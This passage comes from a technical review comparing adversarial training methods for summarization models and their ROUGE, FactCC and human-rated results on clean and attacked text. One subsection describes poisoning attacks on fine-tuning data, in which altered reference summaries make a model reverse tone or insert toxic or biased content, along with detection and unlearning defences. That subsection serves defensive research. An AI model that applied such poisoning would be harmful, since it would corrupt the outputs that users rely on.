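| Model | XSum: ordinary | XSum: FRSUM | CNN/DailyMail: ordinary | CNN/DailyMail: FRSUM |
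|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without pre-training | 53.1% | 49.6% | 48.0% | 43.3% |
| BERTSum (partly pre-trained) | 40.1% | 38.5% | 33.4% | 31.0% |
| T5 | 37.3% | 35.7% | 37.5% | 36.4% |
| BART | 26.7% | 24.3% | 29.0% | 27.5% |

FRSUM lowered the rate for every model, by 1.1 to 4.7 points. The choice of model matters more, since ordinary BART's rate on XSum is 10.6 points below T5's. FRSUM also trains on almost the same comparison that the test measures, so some improvement was to be expected.

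Under this measure, only one false candidate has to succeed, so a document with more names gives an attack more chances. Some "false" candidates may also be acceptable. For example, if the reference has "Barack Obama" and the document also has "Obama", the shorter name seems to count as an attack.

Still, the success rate is related to real errors. Wu and colleagues compared it with the share of summaries that people had judged unfaithful, for the four models in the table and Pegasus. The correlation was 0.57 across both datasets. Within XSum, the five models ranked in the same order on both measures, and within CNN/DailyMail only the order of BERTSum and T5 differed. This agreement may partly reflect general quality, since a better pre-trained model is likely to do well on both.

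Human annotators also counted errors in 100 summaries from each dataset. On CNN/DailyMail, FRSUM cut T5's errors of the kinds it targets from 27.5 to 14.0, averaged over two annotators. On XSum, it cut them from 51.5 to 41.0 according to the paper's total, though the separate counts add up to 42.8. These reductions are proportionally much larger than the changes in T5's success rate, so the rate is a poor guide to how many errors a method will remove.

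### Poisoned fine-tuning data

All these methods assume that the reference summaries in the training data are trustworthy. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, studied attackers who change the summaries but not the documents. A model fine-tuned on such data may reverse the tone of a story, change facts, or add toxic or biased content, even when it summarizes an ordinary document. Training on altered documents does not address this threat and could make it worse, because DASum would pair each poisoned summary with two versions of its document.

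Thota and Nilizadeh look for training pairs with an unusually large influence on the model, check them for suspicious content, and update the weights to raise the loss on those pairs. With 10% of the data poisoned, this removed the unwanted behaviour in 85.3% of cases, compared with 59.0% for a method they call adversarial training. The latter limits the influence of individual training examples, so its score doesn't show how well DASum would do.

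They also tested attackers who adapt to the defence. When the poisoned pairs had a mixture of high, medium and low influence, the defence detected 73.8% of them, down from 90.4%.

A second defence does not need the training data. It measures how much more often a model omits opening sentences after small changes to them. If a model omits them from 10% of clean documents and 40% of altered ones, the relative increase is 3. Clean models averaged 3, poisoned models averaged between 8.2 and 10.9, and the detection threshold was 7.5. A model can cross that threshold only if it omits the opening from fewer than about 12% of clean documents, because the omission rate after the changes cannot exceed 100%. The test may also miss a poisoned model that has had robustness training, since such training is meant to reduce this sensitivity, but Thota and Nilizadeh did not test that combination.

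## Scores on clean documents after adversarial training

Adversarial training with AdvSeq or SSTIA raised ROUGE-1 on clean news articles by 0.6 to 0.9 points, while FreeLB left it almost unchanged and AdvSumm lowered it by 2 to almost 4 points.

The table compares each method with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. Scores are ROUGE-1 except for DASum, where only ROUGE-2 is available. Multi-Neus is a collection of about 3,000 news stories, each covered by a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a centrist article, with one neutral summary. Flan-T5 is a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions.

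| Method | Model and test set | Ordinary training | With the method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASum (ROUGE-2) | BART, Gigaword | 20.09 (published) | 20.75 (derived) | +0.66 |
| SSTIA | BART, Gigaword | 39.29 (published) | 40.56 (derived) | +1.27 |
| | BART, XSum | 45.20 | 45.82 | +0.62 |
| | BART, CNN/DailyMail | 44.08 | 44.76 | +0.68 |
| AdvSeq | BART, XSum | 45.20 | 46.06 | +0.86 |
| | BART, CNN/DailyMail | 44.08 | 44.96 | +0.88 |
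| FreeLB | BART, XSum | 45.20 | 45.25 | +0.05 |
| | BART, CNN/DailyMail | 44.08 | 44.16 | +0.08 |
| FRSUM | BART, XSum | 45.20 | 44.75 | −0.45 |
| | BART, CNN/DailyMail | 43.88 | 43.54 | −0.34 |
| AdvSumm | BART, XSum | 43.45 | 40.02 | −3.43 |
| | BART, Multi-Neus | 45.94 | 43.01 | −2.93 |
| | Flan-T5, XSum | 39.99 | 37.86 | −2.13 |
| | Flan-T5, Multi-Neus | 44.81 | 41.07 | −3.74 |
| Back-translation | BART, XSum | 43.45 | 41.91 | −1.54 |
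| | BART, Multi-Neus | 45.94 | 46.51 | +0.57 |

"Derived" scores are the attacked score plus the drop that the paper states. "Published" scores are those that Aghajanyan and colleagues list for BART.

### Clean scores for DASum

In the DASum paper's abstract, Chen and colleagues claim "higher robustness on noisy, attacked, and clean datasets", but they show the clean scores only in a bar chart without numbers. A few can be calculated from drops reported in the text. On Gigaword, DASum's ROUGE-2 fell by 2.22 points to 18.53, so its clean score was 20.75. The same calculation gives a clean BERTScore of 89.18, but there is no clean BERTScore for BART to compare it with. The text gives no drop for DASum on CNN/DailyMail, where its lead under attack is largest.

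| Gigaword | Clean | Attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, ROUGE-2 | 20.09 (published) | 15.64 | 4.45 |
| DASum, ROUGE-2 | 20.75 (derived) | 18.53 | 2.22 |
| BART, ROUGE-1 | 39.29 (published) | 35.23 | 4.06 |
| SSTIA, ROUGE-1 | 40.56 (derived) | 36.55 | 4.01 |

DASum scores 2.89 ROUGE-2 points higher than BART on attacked sentences and 0.66 points higher on clean ones. The gap is 2.23 points wider under attack because the attack lowers DASum's score less than BART's. So DASum mostly protects against the attack, with perhaps a small improvement on clean text.

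SSTIA's ROUGE-1 lead over BART is almost the same on clean sentences (1.27 points) as on attacked ones (1.32), so the attack lowers both models' scores by almost the same amount. If these figures are right, SSTIA improved the summaries in general without making the model less sensitive to SummAttacker. The attacked scores alone would make SSTIA look like a defence against the attack.

The figures depend on the published BART scores, which there is reason to treat with caution. Chen and colleagues seem to have copied R3F's clean scores from an earlier paper by Aghajanyan and colleagues and measured only the attacked scores themselves. They state that R3F's average ROUGE score fell by 7.33 on CNN/DailyMail. Its three attacked scores average 28.36, so its clean average was 35.69. The scores that Aghajanyan and colleagues published for R3F (44.38, 21.53 and 41.17) have the same average.

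If so, the stated drop compares two different models. If Chen and colleagues' own version of R3F scored one point lower on clean articles than the published one, one point of the 7.33 would come from the difference between the models and not from the attack. Similarly, if their own BART had a clean ROUGE-2 of 19.5, its drop would be 3.86 instead of 4.45, and DASum's clean gain would be 1.25 instead of 0.66. Running every model on both versions of the test set would have settled this with little extra work.

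The paper prints three DASum summaries of clean inputs, and all three are accurate. One is slightly ungrammatical ("philippine president may need heart surgery spokesman say"), while SSTIA's summary of the same sentence ends after "surgery".

### AdvSeq, SSTIA and FreeLB

AdvSeq's results on clean documents are better supported, because Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BART with each method under similar settings and reported all the scores.

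| Training | XSum: ROUGE-1 | XSum: FactCC | XSum: QuestEval | CNN/DailyMail: ROUGE-1 | CNN/DailyMail: FactCC | CNN/DailyMail: QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 45.20 | 23.64 | 45.89 | 44.08 | 76.09 | 51.15 |
| FreeLB | 45.25 | 23.13 | 45.90 | 44.16 | 76.53 | 51.18 |
| R3F | 45.47 | 26.10 | 45.83 | 44.31 | 76.64 | 51.14 |
| SSTIA | 45.82 | 23.89 | 46.05 | 44.76 | 71.69 | 51.20 |
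| AdvGrad alone | 46.13 | 23.49 | 47.82 | 44.57 | 75.06 | 50.67 |
| AdvSwap alone | 45.49 | 24.70 | 47.25 | 44.63 | 74.46 | 51.21 |
| AdvSeq | 46.06 | 24.67 | 47.61 | 44.96 | 72.43 | 51.50 |

AdvSeq beats ordinary BART in ROUGE-1 by almost the same amount on XSum and CNN/DailyMail. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L rose by similar amounts (0.75 to 1.00 points). AdvSeq's lead over SSTIA is much smaller, at 0.24 points on XSum and 0.20 on CNN/DailyMail. SSTIA alters only the decoder input and involves no attack, so most of AdvSeq's ROUGE gain on clean text may not require adversarial examples.

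Combining AdvGrad and AdvSwap into the full AdvSeq method helped on CNN/DailyMail but not on XSum, where AdvGrad alone has slightly higher ROUGE-1 and QuestEval scores. On CNN/DailyMail, AdvGrad alone has a lower QuestEval score than BART (50.67 against 51.15), although Wu and colleagues write that AdvGrad and AdvSwap each improve QuestEval on both datasets.

This comparison is also an independent test of the older methods. Wu and colleagues ran SSTIA, which Xie and colleagues developed, as a competitor and had no motive to make it look good, but it still improved ROUGE on both datasets. R3F's ROUGE-1 gain on CNN/DailyMail was 0.23 points in Wu and colleagues' version, close to the 0.22 in the original paper. FreeAT, a relative of FreeLB that also trains on perturbed embeddings, gained 0.31 points on XSum and lost 0.06 on CNN/DailyMail.

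Outside summarization, AdvSeq's results on unaltered inputs were mostly positive too. On dialogue, it made the reference replies more predictable and ranked a consistent reply first 38.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for BART and 40.9% for SSTIA.

### FactCC against QuestEval

On CNN/DailyMail, AdvSeq's FactCC score fell from 76.09 to 72.43 while its QuestEval score rose from 51.15 to 51.50. Taken at face value, the drop in FactCC suggests noticeably more factual errors, and the rise in QuestEval suggests slightly fewer.

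In the AdvSeq paper, Wu and colleagues favor QuestEval over FactCC because an earlier study, of the summarizer CLIFF, found that QuestEval agrees better with human judgments. But in the FRSUM paper, from the same year and with the same two lead authors, Wu and colleagues rely on FactCC because a large human evaluation found that it agrees well with human judgments on both datasets, and they report no QuestEval scores. The evidence for FRSUM's gains in faithfulness therefore depends partly on a measure that Wu and colleagues discount in the AdvSeq paper.

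Across the ten models in AdvSeq's main comparison, the correlation between ROUGE-1 and FactCC is −0.92 on CNN/DailyMail but only 0.16 on XSum. So on CNN/DailyMail, the models that match the references best tend to have the lowest FactCC scores. The fall in FactCC is therefore not unique to AdvSeq, and SSTIA's score fell even more, by 4.40 points.

Results in the FRSUM paper give further reason to distrust FactCC for comparing models. On CNN/DailyMail, the paper reports FactCC scores alongside the share of summaries that human annotators judged incorrect.

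| Model | FactCC | Summaries judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without pre-training | 83.27 | 74.8% |
| BART | 80.66 | 24.7% |
| BERTSum | 75.73 | 27.2% |
| T5 | 75.32 | 26.7% |

FactCC gives its highest score to the model with by far the most incorrect summaries. The human evaluations come from several studies, so small differences between their results mean little, but this difference is enormous. FactCC may still be useful for comparing two versions of the same model. Its scores are not enough evidence to conclude that AdvSeq made more errors on CNN/DailyMail, and a rise of 0.35 in QuestEval isn't strong evidence that it made fewer.

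### FRSUM's smaller exchange

With FRSUM, BART's FactCC score tends to rise and its ROUGE scores tend to fall, the reverse of the previous result. The table shows the change from ordinary training for all four models.

| Model | XSum: ROUGE-1 | XSum: FactCC | CNN/DailyMail: ROUGE-1 | CNN/DailyMail: FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without pre-training | +0.87 | +4.32 | +1.95 | +0.48 |
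| BERTSum | +0.03 | +0.22 | −0.13 | +1.45 |
| T5 | +0.27 | +0.93 | −0.32 | +1.11 |
| BART | −0.45 | +1.88 | −0.34 | +2.58 |

FactCC and SummaC, two automatic measures of consistency between summary and source, rose in all eight cases. The rise was statistically significant in seven cases for FactCC and three for SummaC. ROUGE-1 rose in four cases and fell in four. The model without pre-training, which had the most room to improve, had the largest gains.

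Human judgments suggest that the small losses in ROUGE did no harm. FRSUM roughly halved the errors it targets in T5's CNN/DailyMail summaries. Its ROUGE-1 was 0.32 points lower than ordinary T5's, but annotators ranked its summary first for informativeness 42.5% of the time, compared with 40.0% for ordinary T5 (ties were possible). Erroneous names from outside the article rose from 0.5 to 2.0 per 100 summaries, but that is too few to show a trend.

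### Human ratings of AdvSeq

For AdvSeq, two professional annotators compared 100 XSum summaries from each of three systems with those from ordinary BART. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.63 for faithfulness and 0.60 for informativeness.

| Compared with ordinary BART | AdvSeq | SSTIA | CLIFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| More faithful | 27.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Equally faithful | 53.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
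| Less faithful | 19.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% |
| More informative | 33.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Equally informative | 43.5% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Less informative | 23.0% | 24.5% | 22.5% |

AdvSeq has the best record on both faithfulness and informativeness, but the sample is small. Excluding ties, it won 27 comparisons on faithfulness and lost 19.5. Two equally good systems would produce a gap at least that wide about a third of the time. On informativeness, it won 33.5 and lost 23, a gap that two equally good systems would match or exceed about a fifth of the time. The ratings are encouraging and show no sign of lower quality on clean articles, but they don't establish an improvement.

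A second set of ratings is clearer, from a task called WIKIPERSON in which models write biographies from tables of facts. Annotators judged AdvSeq's biographies more faithful than BART's in 40% of cases and less faithful in 19%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance, even though AdvSeq's BLEU score fell from 31.30 to 30.37. Overlap scores can mislead here because the reference biographies sometimes contain facts that are not in the table, so a model that sticks to the table loses BLEU points. XSum has a similar problem, as the FRSUM paper notes, because many of its reference summaries mention things that are not in the article.

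The annotators did not rate any CNN/DailyMail summaries, which is where FactCC and QuestEval disagree.

### AdvSumm's loss of quality

*AdvSumm* provides the strongest evidence that adversarial training can damage ordinary summaries. It claims in its abstract to reduce bias "without compromising summarization quality", but ROUGE-1 fell in all four of its comparisons. On XSum, the score fell by 3.43 points, about four times AdvSeq's gain there. The results section describes a trade-off between bias and quality as expected, and perturbation strength as a "knob" that reduces bias but lowers quality.

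The paper measures two kinds of bias. For the first, it uses Wiki-Nationality, an existing dataset whose creators changed only the names in biographical articles. Ordinary BART called a footballer Indian when his name was Ram Gupta and Vietnamese when it was Minh Nguyen. The bias score is the percentage of articles for which the summary gives a different nationality from the article.

The second kind is political framing in Multi-Neus summaries. The score is the sum of the "arousal" values of emotionally positive and negative words, taken from a dictionary that rates how intense each word is.

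| Model | Wrong nationality | XSum ROUGE-1 | Arousal | Multi-Neus ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 5.61% | 43.45 | 2.09 | 45.94 |
| BART with back-translation | 3.96% | 41.91 | 2.17 | 46.51 |
| BART with AdvSumm | 1.76% | 40.02 | 0.92 | 43.01 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.76% | 39.99 | 3.26 | 44.81 |
| Flan-T5 with AdvSumm | 0.72% | 37.86 | 0.84 | 41.07 |

AdvSumm substantially reduced BART's rate of wrong nationalities, from 13.41% to 4.42% for Asian nationalities. Flan-T5 had almost no room for improvement, and AdvSumm lowered its rate by only 0.04 percentage points while reducing ROUGE-1 by 2.13 points. Without AdvSumm, Flan-T5 has about the same ROUGE-1 as BART with AdvSumm and less than half as many wrong nationalities, so switching from BART to Flan-T5 would have worked better.

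Back-translation, which doubled the training set with paraphrases made by translating the text into German and back, had less effect on both bias and quality. It removed under a third of the wrong nationalities and lowered the quality score by 1.54 points. On Multi-Neus, it raised ROUGE-1 slightly but did not reduce arousal. The paper correctly states that the back-translated model outperforms Flan-T5 on framing, but that model is BART, and ordinary BART has a slightly lower arousal score.

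Both bias scores can also improve because the summaries got worse. A summary that leaves out nationalities cannot get one wrong, and a shorter or emptier summary tends to have a lower arousal score because arousal is a sum over words. The test of different perturbation strengths, with Flan-T5 on Multi-Neus, shows how large this effect can be.

| Strength | ROUGE-1 | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.81 | 3.26 |
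| 0.001 | 44.38 | 2.75 |
| 0.01 | 41.07 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 14.52 | 0.45 |

At a strength of 0.1, the model is close to useless as a summarizer but has the best bias score in the table. At 0.001, it loses only 0.43 points of ROUGE-1, but arousal falls by just 16%. The team chose 0.01 as the best compromise. The scores for 0.01 are identical to those in the paper's main results, so the team seems to have made this choice using the test set.

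The paper includes one AdvSumm summary with a plain factual error. The source article reports that a gunman killed two people at a church in Texas before a volunteer guard shot him. The summary adds that he wounded three others, which the article doesn't mention. A second example shows a weakness of the arousal score. A summary about Donald Trump ending a "controversial program" scored zero for positive arousal, which the paper describes as clearly wrong.

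### A comparison with translation

The largest gains on clean inputs come from machine translation, where Cheng and colleagues altered both the source sentence and the decoder input. These gains are in BLEU, so their sizes are not comparable with those of gains in ROUGE.

| Translation task | Ordinary training | With altered inputs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, 2002 test | 44.82 | 47.06 | 2.24 |
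| Chinese to English, 2003 test | 43.68 | 46.48 | 2.80 |
| Chinese to English, 2004 test | 45.60 | 47.39 | 1.79 |
| Chinese to English, 2005 test | 44.57 | 46.58 | 2.01 |
| Chinese to English, 2008 test | 35.07 | 37.38 | 2.31 |
| English to German, smaller model | 27.30 | 28.34 | 1.04 |
| English to German, larger model | 28.40 | 30.01 | 1.61 |

The gain appears on every test set, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is also large compared with the gain from other methods. On the 2006 Chinese sentences that Cheng and colleagues used to choose their settings, altering words raised BLEU by 2.36 points, while gradient perturbations of the embeddings raised it by 0.52. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model quickly learns to absorb small changes to embeddings, which would fit FreeLB's tiny effect on BART.

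Cheng and colleagues also tested these 2006 sentences with some words randomly replaced by similar ones, which is a milder test than an attack. With 15% of the words replaced, their method scored 4.18 points higher than ordinary training. More than half of that lead was already present on clean text, compared with less than a quarter of DASum's ROUGE-2 lead.

Back-translation is a strong competitor in translation as well, though there the term means adding training pairs by translating extra English text into Chinese. With 1.2 million extra sentences, it averaged 44.87 over the five Chinese test sets, compared with 44.98 for Cheng and colleagues' method without any extra text. Using both gave 46.55, so each method added something the other did not.

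### How far to trust the differences

Most of the ROUGE gains have no published significance test. Wu and colleagues mark AdvSeq's QuestEval scores as significantly better than those of all competing methods, but they don't mark its ROUGE scores this way. Judging by See and colleagues' interval of ±0.25 points for CNN/DailyMail, AdvSeq's gain of 0.88 over BART is probably real, but its lead of 0.20 over SSTIA may not be.

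Multi-Neus has only 307 test examples, compared with 11,490 for CNN/DailyMail. Because intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, the Multi-Neus interval would be about six times as wide, or 1.5 points either way. AdvSumm's losses on Multi-Neus are about two to two and a half times that margin. Back-translation's gain of 0.57 is well within the margin.

A significance test on one pair of trained models cannot show how the scores would change if training were repeated with a different random seed. Aghajanyan and colleagues ran ten seeds for their classification tasks but describe no repeats for summarization. Cheng and colleagues used a single trained model for each result. Chen and colleagues answered yes to a conference checklist item about reporting error bars and making clear whether a result is from a single run, but the published version contains only significance marks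 for the attacked scores.

Ordinary BART's scores differ between papers by as much as many of the effects of adversarial training. On XSum, it scores 45.20 in the AdvSeq paper but 43.45 in the AdvSumm paper, a gap twice the size of AdvSeq's gain. AdvSumm started from a weaker summarizer, and its losses might be different with a better one. On CNN/DailyMail, ordinary BART's FactCC score is 76.09 in the AdvSeq paper and 80.66 in the FRSUM paper, a gap larger than the drop AdvSeq caused. One possible reason for this gap is that the FRSUM experiments cut articles off after 512 tokens.

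Even a careful rerun of a baseline can score below the published result, which makes a new method's gain look larger. Wu and colleagues' own BART has a ROUGE-2 score of 20.92 on CNN/DailyMail, while the published score is 21.28. AdvSeq improves on the first by 0.81 points and on the second by 0.45. Comparing models trained in the same way is still the better practice, but the gain over the published score is a useful check.

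### Newer results

Recent studies of other tasks mostly find small gains or losses on clean inputs. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* concludes that models that retrieve or rate texts can become more robust without becoming less effective. For code generation, *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) reports marginal losses on unaltered problems. Altering 50% to 70% of the training data gave the best balance between robustness and accuracy. With 90% or more, robustness kept improving, but accuracy fell.

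*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) found that two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, scored highest on unaltered questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when every training instruction had been altered (66.0% and 78.6%). On school arithmetic, the smaller models did better with fewer altered instructions. Altering an instruction leaves the content of the question intact, so it is a milder change than replacing words in a document to be summarized.

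Newer evidence on summarization itself is limited, partly because *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* gives no absolute clean ROUGE scores for S²R². *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) compares clean scores, but its method is not adversarial training. It restricts the weights in some of T5's layers so that raising an input to those layers can never lower their output. ROUGE fell modestly on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and the paper cites overlapping confidence intervals as evidence that the model remains competitive. But it used only 200 articles from each dataset and one random seed. By the same square-root rule, the interval for 200 CNN/DailyMail articles is almost two points either way, so a loss as large as AdvSeq's gain could easily go undetected.

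## Why clean scores rise in some studies and fall in others

AdvSeq raised BART's ROUGE-1 on clean XSum articles by 0.86 points, and AdvSumm lowered it by 3.43. One theory is that a robust model must give up clues that are useful on ordinary text, which would explain a loss. Another is that training on altered examples prevents overfitting, which would explain a gain. The outcome may also depend on how strong the perturbation is, whether the model still trains on clean examples, and whether the reference summaries still fit the altered documents.

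### Useful clues that an attacker can change

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. With 10,000 weak features, the task is

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } 0.95\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{10001} \sim \mathcal{N}(0.03\,y,\; 1).$$

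A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, which puts the mean of 0.03 three standard deviations from zero. The average therefore has the label's sign 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06. This moves the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1, so their average almost always has the wrong sign. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign.

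| Classifier relies on | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that on this task, a classifier with a clean accuracy of $1-\delta$ has an accuracy of at most $19\delta$ under attack. A classifier that scores 99% on clean examples can therefore score at most 19% under attack, and one that scores 96% can score at most 76%. More training data would not raise these limits, because they come from the task itself.

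Sentence position is a similar clue in news summarization, so a summarizer trained to ignore it should handle reordered articles better but do worse on ordinary ones.

Synonyms are different because, if a substitution preserves the meaning, a careful reader could write the same summary from either version, so robustness need not lower clean scores. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument about image changes that people can't see. Tsipras and colleagues argue, however, that models sometimes beat people on benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile clues that people ignore. Such clues may also raise ROUGE scores, since a model that treats "attorney" and "lawyer" as interchangeable will sometimes lose overlap with the reference summary without making an error.

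Work from 2026 still finds that making models more robust can worsen their performance on clean inputs. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, except in a special case, adversarial training leaves a simplified transformer with extra error on clean inputs even with unlimited data. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026), clean accuracy fell by roughly 1% to 2%. The review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this trade-off the most studied limit on robustness methods.

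### How correct extra examples can raise the error

A clean score can fall even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists. Raghunathan and colleagues show this with a model that multiplies each of three inputs by a weight and adds the results. The numbers here are invented to fit their example.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is the input (0, 0, 1), with the correct output 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the training procedure picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). If we add the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong.

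If the inputs vary independently around zero, with variance 1 for the first and 10 for the second, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. The error almost triples even though the new label is correct and the original example is still in the training set. A third example that determined the remaining weight would reduce the error to zero.

In this account, adversarial training hurts performance on clean inputs because there is too little training data. As evidence, Raghunathan and colleagues showed that on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as the training set grew.

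### When altered examples act as regularisation

Regularisation is anything in training that reduces how much a model fits the quirks of its training examples. Altered examples can do this by training the model to ignore differences that don't matter. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, when there were few training images. As the number of images grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained models were less accurate on clean images than normally trained ones.

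This is the opposite of the trend Raghunathan and colleagues report, where more data reduced the loss of accuracy on clean inputs. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since they come from different images and attacks. On MNIST, resistance to small pixel changes is useful, and a model trained on few examples has not yet learned it. Tsipras and colleagues found a weaker benefit on CIFAR-10 and suggest that this kind of resistance may matter less there.

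Results on language-understanding tasks fit the regularisation account fairly well. Zhu and colleagues report that FreeLB raised BERT-base's average score on GLUE, a set of such tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. The score of RoBERTa-large, a stronger model with less room to improve, rose only from 88.5 to 88.8. SMART's gains were also much larger on a small dataset than on a large one.

Dataset size does not explain the pattern in summarization. AdvSeq improved clean scores with more than 200,000 training pairs, while AdvSumm lowered them on Multi-Neus, which has only 2,453. If a shortage of data were enough to make perturbations helpful, Multi-Neus should have benefited most.

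### Perturbation strength

The Flan-T5 experiment in *AdvSumm* gives the most direct evidence on strength. At a strength of zero, the method is the same as ordinary training, and the model scored 44.81 ROUGE-1 on Multi-Neus.

| Strength | ROUGE-1 | Points lost | Points lost ÷ strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 44.38 | 0.43 | 430 |
| 0.01 | 41.07 | 3.74 | 374 |
| 0.1 | 14.52 | 30.29 | 303 |

The loss grew almost in proportion to the strength of the perturbation, becoming eight or nine times as large with each tenfold increase. The perturbation showed no sign of helping at any strength. However, the loss at 0.001 is well within the margin of error of about 1.5 points for a test set of this size, so a small gain there is possible.

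The AdvSumm experiment does not isolate the effect of perturbation strength. AdvSumm never trains on clean encoder outputs, so a stronger perturbation also widens the gap between training and use. The same perturbations might lower clean scores less if the model also trained on clean encoder outputs.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tested training that combined perturbed embeddings with a loss on clean examples. The team tried several strengths and aimed for the one with the lowest loss on clean held-out data. The average benchmark score rose from 57.0 to 58.1 for models that search for documents and from 61.5 to 62.2 for models that re-rank search results, but stayed at 63.3 for models that rate chatbot answers.

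Choosing the strength of adversarial training by clean loss favours settings that do well on clean text, but the benchmark scores are a fairer test because they come from other data. Strength still mattered, since combining four kinds of adversarial training at high strength gave the rating model a higher clean loss than a model trained without any.

### A loss on clean examples

DASum and AdvSeq both keep the ordinary loss on the original document, and AdvSumm does not. This is a plausible reason for their different clean scores, because the ordinary loss directly penalizes a model for getting worse at its normal task. (DASum's version is not entirely clean, since Chen and colleagues also added spelling errors to the original documents.)

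Tsipras and colleagues tested this idea in a controlled experiment on images. They trained some models only on attacked images and others on batches that were half clean and half attacked. The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Attack strength is the largest change allowed to a pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Strength | Ordinary training | Half clean, half attacked | Attacked only | Share of the loss avoided |
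|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20% | 90.13% | 89.64% | 19% |
| 4/255 | 92.20% | 88.27% | 86.54% | 31% |
| 8/255 | 92.20% | 84.72% | 79.57% | 41% |

Including clean images in training always reduced the drop in clean accuracy, and it helped more as the attack got stronger, but it never prevented half of the drop. It also lowered accuracy under attack, from 41.93% to 37.56% at the highest strength. On MNIST, it prevented 93% of a much smaller drop at the highest strength of this kind of attack. If adding a training loss on clean inputs prevented 41% of AdvSumm's 3.43-point drop on XSum, about two points would remain, so the lack of that training loss may explain only part of the drop.

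Other summarization results also show that including a training loss on clean inputs doesn't determine whether clean scores rise or fall. FRSUM includes one, yet BART's ROUGE-1 fell slightly on both datasets. With back-translation, BART lost 1.54 points on XSum even though the original documents stayed in the training data. FreeLB trains only on perturbed embeddings, but BART's clean scores barely changed, perhaps because the perturbations were small.

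The training target for the altered input may also matter. Wu and colleagues found that nearly all of AdvGrad's gain disappeared without its consistency loss, which uses the model's own clean prediction as the target. A proof by Raghunathan and colleagues gives this approach some theoretical support. In linear regression without noise, a robust model has no extra clean error if training also pulls its predictions on unlabelled inputs towards those of an ordinary model. AdvSeq's loss is similar, but the proof does not cover it because its target comes from the model being trained, not a separate, finished one.

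According to *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021), earlier attempts to train image models on clean and attacked images together had lowered clean accuracy. AdvProp, from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), also adds the losses on clean and attacked images, but it uses separate normalisation layers for attacked images and discards those layers after training. This raised clean accuracy above that of clean-only training. Normalisation layers in these models rescale values using averages over a whole batch, so attacked images had been distorting the averages for clean ones. BART normalises each token separately, so it doesn't have this particular problem.

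AdvSeq and AdvSumm also differ in their perturbations and in the quality of their ordinary BART models, so the clean loss is only one likely reason for their opposite effects.

### References that no longer fit the document

When a substitution changes a fact, training on the old summary teaches the model to ignore what the document states.

Suppose a training set has 90 stories about wildfires and 30 about bonfires. An attack adds a copy of each wildfire story with "wildfire" changed to "bonfire", but leaves "wildfire" in the reference summary. Now 120 documents contain "bonfire", and 90 of them have references that use "wildfire". If nothing else distinguishes these stories, the loss is lowest when the model gives "wildfire" a probability of 90/120, or 75%, so it will write "wildfire" about real bonfires.

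This fault would barely affect the clean score, because summaries of the original wildfire stories would remain correct and real bonfires are rare in the news. The context also helps, since a story about mass evacuations is probably about a wildfire. But then the model learns to rely on the context more than the stated word, which leads to errors whenever a document reports something unusual.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied this fault, known as excessive invariance, in image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, an invariance-based one changes the correct answer without changing the model's. In their opening example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an excessively invariant model still classifies it as a 3.

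One study tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of MNIST test images, no change within a certain limit could alter its correct answer. But some changes within that limit altered the digit itself, so the guarantee forced the classifier to keep an answer that was no longer right. The classifier agreed with people on only 60% of the images that an algorithm had changed in this way, and on only 12% of those changed by hand.

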